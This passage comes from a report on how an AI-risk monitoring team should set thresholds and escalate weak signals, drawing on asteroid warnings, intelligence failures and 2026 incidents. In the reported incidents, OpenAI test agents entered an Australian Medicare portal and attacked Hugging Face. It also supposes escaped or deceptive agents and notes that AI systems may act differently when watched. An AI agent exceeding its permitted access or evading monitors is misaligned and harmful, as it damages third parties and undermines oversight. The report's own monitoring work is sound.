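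Invented signals can fill part of this gap. If software keeps all 30 test items on a scenario, it could still miss up to about 10 per cent of such items. After 300 items without a miss, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. Software can process 300 items far more cheaply than an analyst can, but somebody has to write them. If the team uses the same language model to write and screen the items, they will match the model's existing representation of the scenario, and it will probably recognise them easily. Early reports of real incidents make better tests, especially if they were written before anyone understood what had happened and after the model's training ended.

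Unfamiliar signals are the hardest to notice. Tse, writing about the Singapore centre's weekly meetings, reports that AI seems to underrate recent or local signals because its training data contain little about them. Tse says automation can sift more material for what people already know to look for, but adds that "AI doesn't do 'weird' very well." The centre's staff therefore prefer to find signals themselves and let AI help with the analysis. The post gives an impression from practice, without measurements, of tools that are changing quickly, and it doesn't represent the centre's official position. But it fits how our team uses its software, which compares each item with known scenarios. A team can test the claim by having staff and software each choose 20 items from the same week's material, then checking all of them without knowing who chose which.

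Running the same model several times is a weak safeguard against missed signals. Suppose each of three copies misses one relevant item in ten, and the team keeps anything that at least one copy flags. If the misses were independent, all three copies would miss only one relevant item in 1,000. But the copies were trained on the same material, and if unfamiliar wording causes every miss, they will all miss the same items and the team will still lose one in ten. Models from different developers may differ more, though much of their training material probably overlaps. Two monitoring bodies that use the same model can also miss the same post, and each may take the other's silence as reassurance although no person at either has read it.

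Filtering software also changes what the analyst sees. If it discards only harmless items, real signals make up a larger share of what remains, which should help the analyst notice them. If it also handles the obvious attacks, as an email filter does, the analyst sees fewer real examples and gets less practice with them. Computer security researchers call this the prevalence paradox, because better filters can leave people more vulnerable to whatever gets through.

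Suppose one real sign of a tail scenario arrives every ten weeks, among 20,000 other items. The software keeps such signs 80 per cent of the time and passes on 50 items a week, so about one in 625 of the items analysts see (0.16 per cent) is real. Players of the baggage game found 27 per cent of targets at about that frequency. If analysts also found 27 per cent, the software and analysts together would catch about 22 per cent of the real signs. Improving the software's recall to 95 per cent would raise this only to 26 per cent, while helping analysts recognise 60 per cent of the real signs that reach them would raise it to 48 per cent.

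The game's figure may not apply to people who spend 24 minutes on each item. Still, the calculation is a reason to test the analysts before buying better software. Adding three invented signals a week would raise the share of checked items that analysts should recognise as signals from 0.16 per cent to about 6 per cent.

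## How strong a signal must be to start active analysis

An analyst who recognises a possible sign of a tail scenario must decide whether to propose active analysis, which would take two people off other work for a week. Waiting for strong evidence would avoid many wasted weeks, but in the case of a self-copying AI system, there may be too many copies to remove by the time it appears.

### The cost of analysis and the loss it could avert

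The team should start an analysis when

p × L > C.

A signal is strong enough to start active analysis when p exceeds C ÷ L. Here p is the probability, after the signal, that the scenario is under way, L is the average loss the analysis would avert if it is, and C is the harm the same hours would have prevented in other work. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and use it to decide, for instance, what chance of frost justifies heating an orchard.

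In the earlier example of the deceptive account on a developers' forum, L is £50 million because there is a one in two chance of preventing £100 million of damage. If each of the 80 hours would otherwise prevent £400 of fraud, C is £32,000 and the threshold is 0.064 per cent, or about one in 1,600. If each hour would prevent £2,000 of fraud, the threshold rises to 0.32 per cent, or about one in 300. An analyst who waited until the scenario was more likely than not would be setting the threshold at least 150 times too high.

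Even a terrible scenario can have a high threshold, because L depends on what the analysis can achieve. The rule assumes that the team must decide now. If better evidence will arrive in three days and waiting does little harm, the team should usually wait, even if the signal already passes the threshold.

### From a signal to a probability

To work out p, the analyst needs an estimate of how likely the scenario was before the signal arrived. Suppose a scenario has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any year and would go unnoticed for about five weeks, a tenth of a year. The chance that it is under way unnoticed in a given week is then about one in 1,000.

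Now a signal arrives that is 50 times likelier if the scenario is real than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the odds by that factor, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 999) × 50 = 50 ÷ 999.

If the scenario is under way in 100 out of 100,000 weeks, and the signal appears in half of those 100 weeks and in 1 per cent of the others, it appears 50 times with the scenario and 999 times without it. When the signal appears, the odds that the scenario is under way are therefore 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50 ÷ 1,049, or about 4.8 per cent.

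The scenario is therefore still about 95 per cent likely to be false, but its 4.8 per cent probability is 15 times the higher of the two thresholds, so the team should investigate. The same signal would result in a lower probability if the scenario had been less likely to begin with.

| Chance before the signal | Chance after it | False alarms for each real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 2 |
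| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

A starting chance of one in 10,000 justifies 80 hours at either threshold, while one in 100,000 is too low at both. Since estimates of rare events can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the team shouldn't give much weight to small differences in p.

The likelihood ratio is also partly a guess, because nobody can count how often a signal accompanies a scenario that has never happened. But the team can count how often the signal occurs in ordinary weeks, and this sets an upper limit on the ratio, since no signal can appear in more than 100 per cent of real cases. An event that occurs in 1 per cent of ordinary weeks can multiply the odds by at most 100, and one that occurs in half of them can at most double the odds, however alarming it looks.

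### When capacity sets a higher threshold

The cost-loss rule can justify far more work than a team is able to do. Our ten analysts reserve 20 hours a week for first checks, or 24 minutes for each of the 50 items that the software keeps. That is enough time to dismiss an obvious prank, but seldom enough to tell whether an item justifies taking two people off their work. Suppose a check thorough enough to tell takes four hours. The 20 hours then cover at most five items, or 0.25 per cent of the 2,000 that arrive each week. If the team wrongly sent 1 per cent of harmless items for this check, checking them would take 80 hours, which is all the time it has left after routine work.

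A limit this tight means missing many real signals. In the earlier model of suspicion scores, where harmless items average 0 and real signals average 2, a team that sends 1 per cent of harmless items on for checking misses 63 per cent of real signals. If it sends on only 0.25 per cent, it misses 79 per cent. Better sources or software could help the team distinguish real signals from harmless items, so that it misses fewer without spending more hours on checks. If they raised the average score of real signals to 4, the team could send on the same 0.25 per cent of harmless items and miss only 12 per cent of real signals.

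When capacity is the limit, checking one item means not checking another. The team should rank the week's candidates by probability times avertable loss per hour of checking and work down the list, so the cut-off will be higher in a busy week. It should also record the items that passed the cost-loss test but were never checked. Otherwise, the people who set the budget will see only a manageable number of investigations and won't know how many worthwhile ones the team had to skip.

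### Signals that build up slowly

Some dangers may first appear as a run of slightly unusual weeks, none of which would justify an analysis by itself. An evidence score can combine them. The standard version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each week, the analyst calculates

new score = max {0, old score + evidence from this week's reading},

where the evidence is the natural logarithm of the reading's likelihood ratio. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't offset the evidence of a later change.

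Suppose the reading is the weekly number of complaints about stolen cloud accounts, measured in standard deviations above its usual level. The team wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the average. If the readings follow a bell curve, each week's evidence is the reading minus 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3, 1.8 and 1.6 then give scores of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.9. No single week is remarkable, but after six weeks the score is almost three-quarters of the way to a threshold of 4.

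The team can set the threshold at the natural logarithm (ln) of the number of readings it wants between false alarms. By the earlier formula from Halme and Koivunen, the delay in readings is then about the threshold divided by the information in each reading, which is 0.5 here. If the team takes weekly readings and accepts one false alarm every ten years, the delay is ln 520 ÷ 0.5, or about 12 weeks. If it accepts one a year, the delay is ln 52 ÷ 0.5, or about 8 weeks. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. The team could reduce these delays to about 9 and 5 weeks by using simulation to set the thresholds.

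Allowing one false alarm a year instead of one a decade would add about nine analyses, or 720 hours of work, per decade. That extra work is worthwhile for a danger that doubles every month, but not for one that develops over several years. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version of CUSUM for losses that grow by a constant factor each period. The analyst adds the logarithm of that factor to the score every period, so if losses grew by 20 per cent a week, the analyst would add an extra 0.18 each week.

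False alarms also add up when a team keeps several scores. Five scores that each produce one false alarm per decade together produce one every two years. Kartzman and colleagues similarly prove that, with their method, watching M streams shortens the average time between false alarms by at most a factor of M. To keep the total to one per decade, the team could limit each score to one every 50 years, which would add about three weeks to the delay.

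Analysts seldom know how large a change to expect. When they don't, Kartzman and colleagues calculate the score for every possible starting date and every size of change, and keep the highest. If the readings follow a bell curve, the highest score for a given starting date is the square of the sum of the readings since that date, divided by twice the number of readings. Four readings that add up to 6 give 36 ÷ 8, or 4.5. Testing more explanations requires a somewhat higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

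If the team can estimate the chance that a change begins in any given week, it can track the probability that one has already begun. Albert Shiryaev showed in the 1960s that the best rule is to raise the alarm when that probability passes a fixed level. His proof assumes that the weekly chance stays constant until the change begins and that each week of delay does equal harm. Shiryaev's rule resembles the cost-loss rule, but its threshold also accounts for the option of waiting for another reading.

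All these methods need a stable idea of what is normal. As more people use AI agents, complaints about them will increase even if each agent behaves as well as before. The analyst should therefore measure complaints per thousand agents, if anyone publishes the number of agents, or compare each week's complaints with the recent trend.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers agreed on thresholds for asteroid warnings years before they first had to use them. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a worldwide group of observers and orbit specialists, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is a forum of space agencies. The thresholds below come from SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018).

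| Step | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 per cent threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. It also chose a figure that people and governments could understand. Planning for space missions starts at a lower probability than preparation on the ground because missions need more time. Emergency planners also need to know roughly where the asteroid might land before they can start.

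A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reconstructed the response from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. NASA's planetary defence office coordinated much of that response and also commissioned the review, so the review's praise for the office deserves some caution.

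| Date | Estimated chance of impact in 2032 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% at first | Routine observations by other telescopes |
| 31 December | High enough for Level 1 on the Torino hazard scale | An alert to NASA's planetary defence office |
| 27–30 January 2025 | Over 1% | Notices to NASA's leaders, other US agencies, the United Nations and its member states |
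| By 10 February | About 2% | Approval of about four hours' observing with the James Webb telescope |
| 18 February | 3.1%, the peak | No new step, since the next threshold was 10% |
| 20–21 February | Below 1% | More observations to confirm the fall |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The all-clear |

The formal warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3 per cent. It was the first IAWN had issued outside an exercise.

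The probability rose before it fell because astronomers were narrowing down the asteroid's path. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on a line 100 Earths long on the date in question. The chance of a hit is then 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 33 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If they shorten it again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. If the estimates are well calibrated, at most a third of asteroids with a 1 per cent chance would ever reach 3 per cent, and 97 per cent of those would still miss.

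Some of the best evidence could be collected only before most people knew they needed it. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed the asteroid until about 29 December, and an infrared telescope in Hawaii until 2 January. But their users received no automatic alert, and the radar's three operators were away for the holidays. A radar specialist told Borzych that an alert by 28 December would probably have led to a detection, which might have kept the asteroid from reaching Level 1. Borzych considers that outcome unlikely because there was so little time. In April 2025, the asteroid network tested automatic Level 1 alerts on another asteroid.

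Someone outside the formal system gave an earlier warning. On 14 January, almost two weeks before the asteroid's estimated chance of impact passed 1 per cent, a member of the B612 Foundation, a private asteroid-defence group, told the astronomer Andy Rivkin about it. Rivkin asked NASA whether he should request time on the Webb telescope, and NASA encouraged him.

The asteroid's size could have affected whether mission planning should start, since the estimate of 40 to 90 metres included the 50-metre threshold. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained that visible light alone can't distinguish a small, reflective asteroid from a large, dark one, but the Webb telescope can measure the heat an asteroid gives off. In *JWST as a Planetary Defense Asset*, Rivkin, MacLennan and colleagues (2025) put the diameter at 60 metres, plus or minus 7, with a 92 per cent chance that it exceeded 50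 metres. They sent IAWN the result about 30 hours after receiving the data. By then it was late March and the danger to the Earth had passed, so the measurement was mainly useful as practice.

The asteroid already seemed to meet the criteria for mission planning, but SMPAG decided in early February that specific recommendations would be premature. It planned to reconsider when the asteroid faded from view in April or May. The probability fell later that month, but this doesn't prove that waiting was right, because waiting would have looked right in about 97 of 100 such cases. A later study found that a spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 to inspect the asteroid, but the engineer who led the study said that nobody could currently prepare one that fast, so a three-month delay might have mattered.

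On 4 February, IAWN (2025) also decided that it would issue its next notice if the probability rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid became too faint to observe, leaving the risk unresolved. When the probability did fall below 1 per cent, IAWN waited for further observations to confirm the drop before sending the all-clear, according to its *Final Notification* (2025).

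The asteroid could still have hit the Moon, and by June 2025 the chance was 4.3 per cent, higher than the peak for the Earth. Neither IAWN nor NASA's office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts, but debris could have endangered satellites and astronauts, so astronomers again asked for discretionary time on Webb. According to NASA, no other telescope could see the asteroid before 2028. Farnocchia, Burdanov and colleagues, in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used observations from 18 and 26 February 2026 to reduce the uncertainty about the lunar encounter by a factor of more than 30. IAWN's *2024 YR4* gives the chance of a lunar impact as zero from 5 March, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* puts the expected distance from the Moon at more than 20,000 kilometres.

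One asteroid isn't enough to judge whether 1 per cent is a good threshold, and the workload at any threshold will change. Borzych reports that two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones. Two or three asteroids a year now reach Level 1, and experts' forecasts range from several a year to one a month. AI monitoring has the same problem, since a threshold that triggers five analyses this year could trigger 50 when more people use agents and software detects more of the agents' misbehaviour.

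### How AI differs from asteroids

Astronomers agree on the physics of an asteroid's path. At the peak, three centres working separately put the chance of impact at 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 per cent. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable theory, and the estimates of two groups in the exercise described earlier differed by a factor of about 170. Whether an AI scenario passes a 1 per cent threshold may therefore depend mostly on which forecasters the team asks.

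Astronomers can also usually measure an asteroid again. At least 63 observatories and other instruments published more than 500 observations of 2024 YR4. But an AI monitoring team may get one vague report, and by the time it asks for details, the company involved may have deleted its logs. The team should therefore ask for logs as soon as it suspects something, even if the signal is far too weak to justify an analysis. The request takes ten minutes to write, and the company can delete the logs later if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

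People and AI systems may change their behavior when they know they are being watched. If a team announces that three reports will start an investigation, a careful attacker may stop at two. A company may also report fewer incidents if each report leads to weeks of questions. The team can publish its general method and give the exact thresholds only to an outside auditor, who can check that the team follows them. It can also investigate a few randomly chosen signals below the threshold, so that staying just under it doesn't guarantee escaping attention.

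SMPAG could consider waiting three months because the possible impact was nearly eight years away. For some AI dangers, a team would have only days to respond, so it can't always wait for the probability estimate to stabilize.

### Kinds of trigger

Besides using a probability to trigger active analysis, the team could respond to certain events or trends, or let an analyst insist on an investigation. The Institute for Security and Technology's alert levels combine several of these triggers, which is one reason the summer's incident at Hugging Face was so hard to assign to a level.

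| Trigger | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One severe event | Fast dangers | Misses gradual changes |
| Several independent weak signals | Hidden activity that leaves scattered traces | Copies of one report can look like several |
| Rate of change | Common events that are becoming more common | Changes in reporting can look like real changes |
| Forecast crossing a level | Slow dangers | Depends on the choice of forecasters |
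| Analyst's right to escalate | Dangers that no criterion covers | Analysts may pursue favourite worries |

A severe event should start an analysis quickly, but only of the scenarios it is relevant to. A £100 million fraud by people using AI would be severe, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system could copy itself. The analyst should also confirm that the event happened, since a hoax could otherwise take up two people's time for a week.

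Weak signals are useful together only if they are independent. Suppose a scenario has a one in 1,000 chance of being under way, and each of three signals is five times more likely to appear if it is. One signal raises the chance to 0.5 per cent, and all three together raise it to 11 per cent. But if all three come from the same forum post, they count as one signal and the chance is still 0.5 per cent. Before combining signals, the analyst must trace each one to its source and check whether the person who reported it had seen the others.

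A rate-of-change trigger, such as the evidence score, can detect a growing danger even when individual cases have become too common to investigate. A sudden increase in press coverage can also set off the trigger, so the analyst should check whether the count has risen in a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims.

Forecasts can move back and forth across a threshold even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. When the three centres first assessed 2024 YR4, their probabilities were within 20 per cent of one another, but two centres placed it at Level 1 and the third at Level 0. A team can prevent repeated starts and stops by setting a lower threshold for ending an analysis than for starting one. If it starts at 1 per cent and stops below 0.5 per cent, a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent won't interrupt the work.

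The tip to Rivkin shows why analysts should be able to use their own judgement as well as the fixed criteria. A monitoring team could let each analyst demand a few four-hour checks a year, even when a signal meets none of the criteria. The analyst wouldn't need permission, but would write down beforehand what they expected to find so that colleagues could later compare it with the result. The yearly limit would stop any one analyst from using up the team's hours.

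### A staged scheme for the team

Our team can use quick checks to decide which signals deserve longer ones. Analysts could spend ten minutes, instead of 24, on each of the 50 items that software keeps and the three invented test signals. This would take just under nine of the week's 20 hours. The other 11 hours allow two thorough checks a week, plus four a year for each of the ten analysts to use as they choose. That is about 144 thorough checks a year, or 576 hours. A full active analysis of all 144 signals would take 11,520 hours, more than half the team's working year.

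| Stage | Condition for starting | Owner | Hours | Time limit | Rule for standing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look | Software keeps the item | Analyst on reserve duty | 10 minutes | End of next working day | File it with a one-line reason if an innocent explanation fits or other items have a better claim to a check |
| Thorough check | One of the week's two strongest candidates, or an analyst uses a personal escalation | A second analyst | 4 | Two working days | File it if the probability is below 0.1% |
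| Watch | Probability of 0.1% to 1%, or a slow trend | Analyst who knows the scenario | 15 minutes a week | 12 weeks | Close it if the evidence score is zero at the end, otherwise extend once |
| Active analysis | Probability over 1%, an evidence score above 6.3, or a confirmed severe event | Manager who can take analysts off routine work | 80 | One week, renewable once | Close it if two analysts separately put the probability below 0.5%. If the evidence runs out first, return to the watch stage and set a date for looking again |

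The watch stage uses time from the weekly four-hour look at each scenario. With a threshold score of 6.3, each watched trend produces about one false alarm in ten years. The 12-week limit matches the estimated delay. If readings had really risen by one standard deviation, the score would rarely be zero after 12 weeks.

The 1 per cent level for active analysis is above both cost-loss thresholds, which leaves some room for error in the estimates. The team can also use it to check its probabilities against its forecasts. On its earlier assumptions, the team expects one real case about every twenty years. If every analysis has at least a 1 per cent chance of being justified, and each real case leads to one analysis, the team should start no more than about five a year. Five would take 400 hours, or about 2 per cent of its capacity. If the team starts fifteen, its analysts are probably overestimating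 the strength of signals, or the scenarios are more likely than it assumed.

The volunteer's report of a deceptive account has a 0.2 per cent chance of involving an escaped agent. At the first look, the analyst asks the forum to keep the account's records and proposes a thorough check. During that check, a colleague finds two other volunteers who received similar messages. If finding them is ten times more likely with an escaped agent than without one, the probability rises to about 2 per cent and the manager starts an active analysis.

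Two analysts then ask AI companies to search their logs for the agent. If the search would find a real agent 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing divides the odds by five, and the probability falls to 0.4 per cent. The team can close the case once a second analyst agrees. But if the companies search so carelessly that they would find only 30 per cent of real agents, the probability is still 1.4 per cent. IAWN similarly advises astronomers to use failed searches only as a last resort, with expert review, because they are hard to interpret correctly.

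At the end of the week, the manager should renew the analysis only if what the analysts could still find out would justify another 80 hours, regardless of the 80 already spent. If two signals qualify in the same week, the manager starts with the one that has the higher probability times avertable loss, and can begin the other by dropping routine tasks from a list agreed in advance.

Once a month, an analyst should use one of the thorough checks on an item chosen at random from those the team filed after a first look. Twelve checks a year are too few to measure how often the team misses rare signals, but they may reveal a careless habit, such as filing every anonymous report without checking it further.

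A confirmed severe event can skip the earlier stages. If the danger could become irreversible within two days, the duty analyst should be able to begin active analysis at once, even outside working hours, and tell the manager afterwards.

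## Whether warnings are passed on and acted upon

An active analysis prevents harm only if its result reaches somebody who believes it and can act on it. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of warning in US intelligence, Proctor (2024) therefore defines warning partly as communication. Analysts have to persuade people with the authority to act, and do so early enough for them to decide and carry out the decision. Proctor also thinks warning needs a different mindset from ordinary analysis, one that focuses on what is possible rather than what is most likely.

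People who design monitoring organisations disagree about whether analysts who watch for unlikely scenarios should have a separate unit or work within a routine team. In a separate unit, they don't lose hours to the weekly report and can contradict the prevailing view without contradicting their own boss. But everyone else may come to regard them as professional pessimists and stop reading their papers. Analysts in a routine team see the latest material and have colleagues who trust them, but deadlines use up their time. Intelligence services have tried both arrangements.

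### The American warning officer

In 1979, the head of US intelligence created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, supported by a warning staff and working groups from several agencies. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes the post's later history. From 1982 the officer reported directly to the head of US intelligence. A task force reviewed warning in 1992, after the agencies had failed to warn of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and found that the officer had never had enough support or responsibility. The task force wanted one official to be unambiguously accountable for warning, which didn't fully happen until 2006.

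James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the post a few years later on the grounds that "every officer is a warning officer". Hanauer and Connell give both 2010 and 2011 as the date. The wish to save money may also have influenced him, because he was shrinking his office at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized* quotes him on cutting functions that were neither core missions nor required by law or executive order.

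Clapper's principle has some merit, since an analyst who reads about Iran all day is more likely to notice a change there than a generalist is. Robert Hutchings and Gregory Treverton, who both chaired the National Intelligence Council, object that such analysts are busy with current events and policymakers' daily requests, and generally have no training in warning. They add that nobody is accountable for a task assigned to everyone. According to Hanauer and Connell, the intelligence director's office now has a Senior Advisor for Warning, which is apparently the old post with a new name and few staff.

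The post's history doesn't settle the dispute. The agencies had a warning officer when they missed both the invasion of Kuwait and India's 1998 nuclear test. Separate units are also easy to attack. In a 2025 fact sheet, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accused its long-range forecasting group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. The office complained, among other things, that a draft report ran counter to the president's national security priorities. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a forecasting group would be of little use for warning if it never contradicted a president's priorities.

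### The CIA's Red Cell

The CIA's Red Cell, a separate unit, continued after the warning officer's post ended. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the agency's director, William Colby, proposed a formal way to challenge its analysts' conclusions. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* explains that nobody ever decided to implement the proposal, but that it helped later attempts, including the Red Cell.

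George Tenet, a later director, ordered the creation of the cell on 12 September 2001. According to an account reposted on the blog Isegoria, he told its founders to tell him things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. They set it up the next morning as a semi-independent unit. In *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, Clement describes a small group, mostly CIA analysts, that began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. Some analysts from other US intelligence agencies have joined it temporarily.

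The cell was set up at the request of the person it was supposed to make uncomfortable, an advantage few such units have. The temporary postings probably help too, because they bring in people with current knowledge who later return to ordinary desks, where they can explain why the cell's papers are worth reading. The cell's long life shows that successive directors wanted to keep it, but a decision that one of its papers changed would be stronger evidence that its warnings are acted upon.

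### Israel before 7 October 2023

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force, and explained away evidence of an imminent attack. An inquiry recommended a remedy, and in 1974 the service created a department, usually called the devil's advocate unit, to contradict its own assessments, according to Al Majalla.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit says he had given four warnings in the previous three weeks. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays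 a television report, gives the dates. He circulated papers on 21 and 26 September to what he described as all the decision-makers in the army and the government, spoke at an intelligence conference on the 26th, and warned the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

This account comes from a letter he wrote in December, when he had every reason to present his warnings well, although other people could check the dates and the distribution list. The passages quoted from it predict a confrontation but don't specify a day or a mass ground assault. By then his unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the unit had lost officers, its commander's rank had fallen, and it had become irrelevant. Betts expected reforms to decay this way during quiet years.

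Analysts and soldiers in ordinary units had more specific evidence. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit reported that Hamas was practising something very similar and preparing to carry it out. A senior officer called the scenario imaginary. The non-commissioned officer had sent her warning by email, so few people outside her team could find it. Lawfare reports that she wrote three warnings in six months. Border observers, mostly young women in a low-status job, reported people examining the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. One commander threatened an observer with a court martial if she kept raising the matter. On 3 October the signals unit briefed the head of military intelligence for 90 minutes and, according to Hanauer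 and Connell, mentioned none of this.

Both arrangements therefore failed in the same autumn. The separate unit's general argument reached senior leaders, who didn't believe it, while the detailed evidence got no further than middle-ranking officers. Hanauer and Connell think isolation helped the unit's head reach an accurate conclusion but left his assessments without context and made them easier to ignore. A paper that combined his argument with the reports of drills would have been harder to dismiss.

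Senior officers may have had too much to read. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter concluded that American officials in 1941 had the clues they needed to expect Japan's attack. They missed it because these "signals" were mixed up with a much larger number of irrelevant clues, or "noise", and the two are easy to tell apart only after the event. Hanauer and Connell agree that Israel's agencies had more data in 2023 than they could analyse well, but they put most of the blame on leaders, because junior people had already picked out the signals and explained them.

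But hindsight affects our view of 2023 as well. After the attack, journalists looked for people who had warned about Gaza, and had no reason to look for people who had warned just as confidently about something that never happened. A fair test would count every warning that reached senior officers that year, and would also include successes, which are studied less. Stein (2024) cites a newspaper article about a major Hamas raid that the same intelligence service foiled in 2014.

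Stein attributes the surprise partly to the worldviews and political priorities of Israel's leaders. The government considered Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank more urgent, and had moved soldiers and intelligence staff away from Gaza. If those worldviews and priorities were the main cause, a better reporting line would only have delivered the warnings faster to people unwilling to accept them.

### What repeated false alarms do to belief

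About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would make their phones more reliable inside Israel. The army's chief of staff discussed the news with other senior officials in the early hours. Hamas had done the same in several earlier exercises, so the officials decided this was probably another exercise and left the border forces as they were.

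The officials may have been right that an exercise was more likely. But even if only one such activation in 20 came before a real attack, they still had to decide whether a 5 per cent chance justified waking people up. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said afterwards that an hour's notice would have been enough to get his soldiers outside with their equipment and alert the security squads in nearby communities. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that small is worth taking even when the chance of an attack is far below 5 per cent.

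An opponent can also produce false alarms deliberately. Hanauer and Connell report that Hamas encouraged demonstrations at the fence so that crowds there would come to look normal.

False alarms change what people think of whoever raises them, too. Suppose a minister knows nothing about a monitoring team's reliability, and at first considers every possible share of correct warnings equally likely. After n false alarms in a row, the chance that the next warning is correct is, by a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace,

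1 ÷ (n + 2).

The minister would give the first warning an even chance of being correct, the fifth (after four false alarms) one in six, and the fourteenth one in 15.

Suppose the team warns whenever it sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and its estimates are accurate. There is about an even chance that its first 13 warnings will all be false alarms. After those 13, the minister's estimate of one in 15, or about 7 per cent, is close to the true 5 per cent. The harm comes if the minister had expected most warnings to come true, concludes that the team is incompetent, and stops reading its warnings.

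Each warning should give a probability and ask for a step that is worth taking at that probability. A minister who has read 13 warnings of a "5 per cent" chance has no reason to feel misled if nothing has happened. US intelligence agencies tie their standard phrases to percentages, with "very likely" meaning roughly 80 per cent. The Israeli observers and analysts had no common scale, according to Hanauer and Connell. Some only described what they had seen, while others were certain that an invasion was coming, which made it easier to dismiss each report as weak or alarmist.

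### The Medicare portal

The dates of two AI incidents in 2026 are documented well enough to show where warnings were delayed. In June, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The harm was small. The agent viewed unpublished statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

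Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which summarises almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The dates 15 and 22 September come from press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

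| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They start to verify the weakness it describes |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
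| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it noticed only because it had begun reviewing past agent activity after the later break-in at Hugging Face.

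Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". The published dates don't show how much of the delay came from establishing the facts and how much came from waiting to share them. OpenAI later said it had wanted to give a detailed account once it had finished investigating, and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

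The warning then took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but Services Australia didn't ask for details until the twelfth day.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and OpenAI's use of a public inbox. His office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 59 per cent of that time to notice the break-in, while the email sat unopened for only a day and a half. If OpenAI had noticed within two weeks and told the agency the same day, the government could have known about the agent before the attack on Hugging Face began, though nobody can say whether that would have changed how OpenAI ran its tests in July.

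### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage give the main dates for the second case. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

| Delay | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Up to 54 days, at OpenAI | Apparently two days or less, at Hugging Face |
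| Understanding | Part of the next 29 days | Seven days from the end of the attack until OpenAI identified its agents |
| Telling others | The rest of the 29 days, then nine days inside the government | Three days from the end of the attack to public disclosure |

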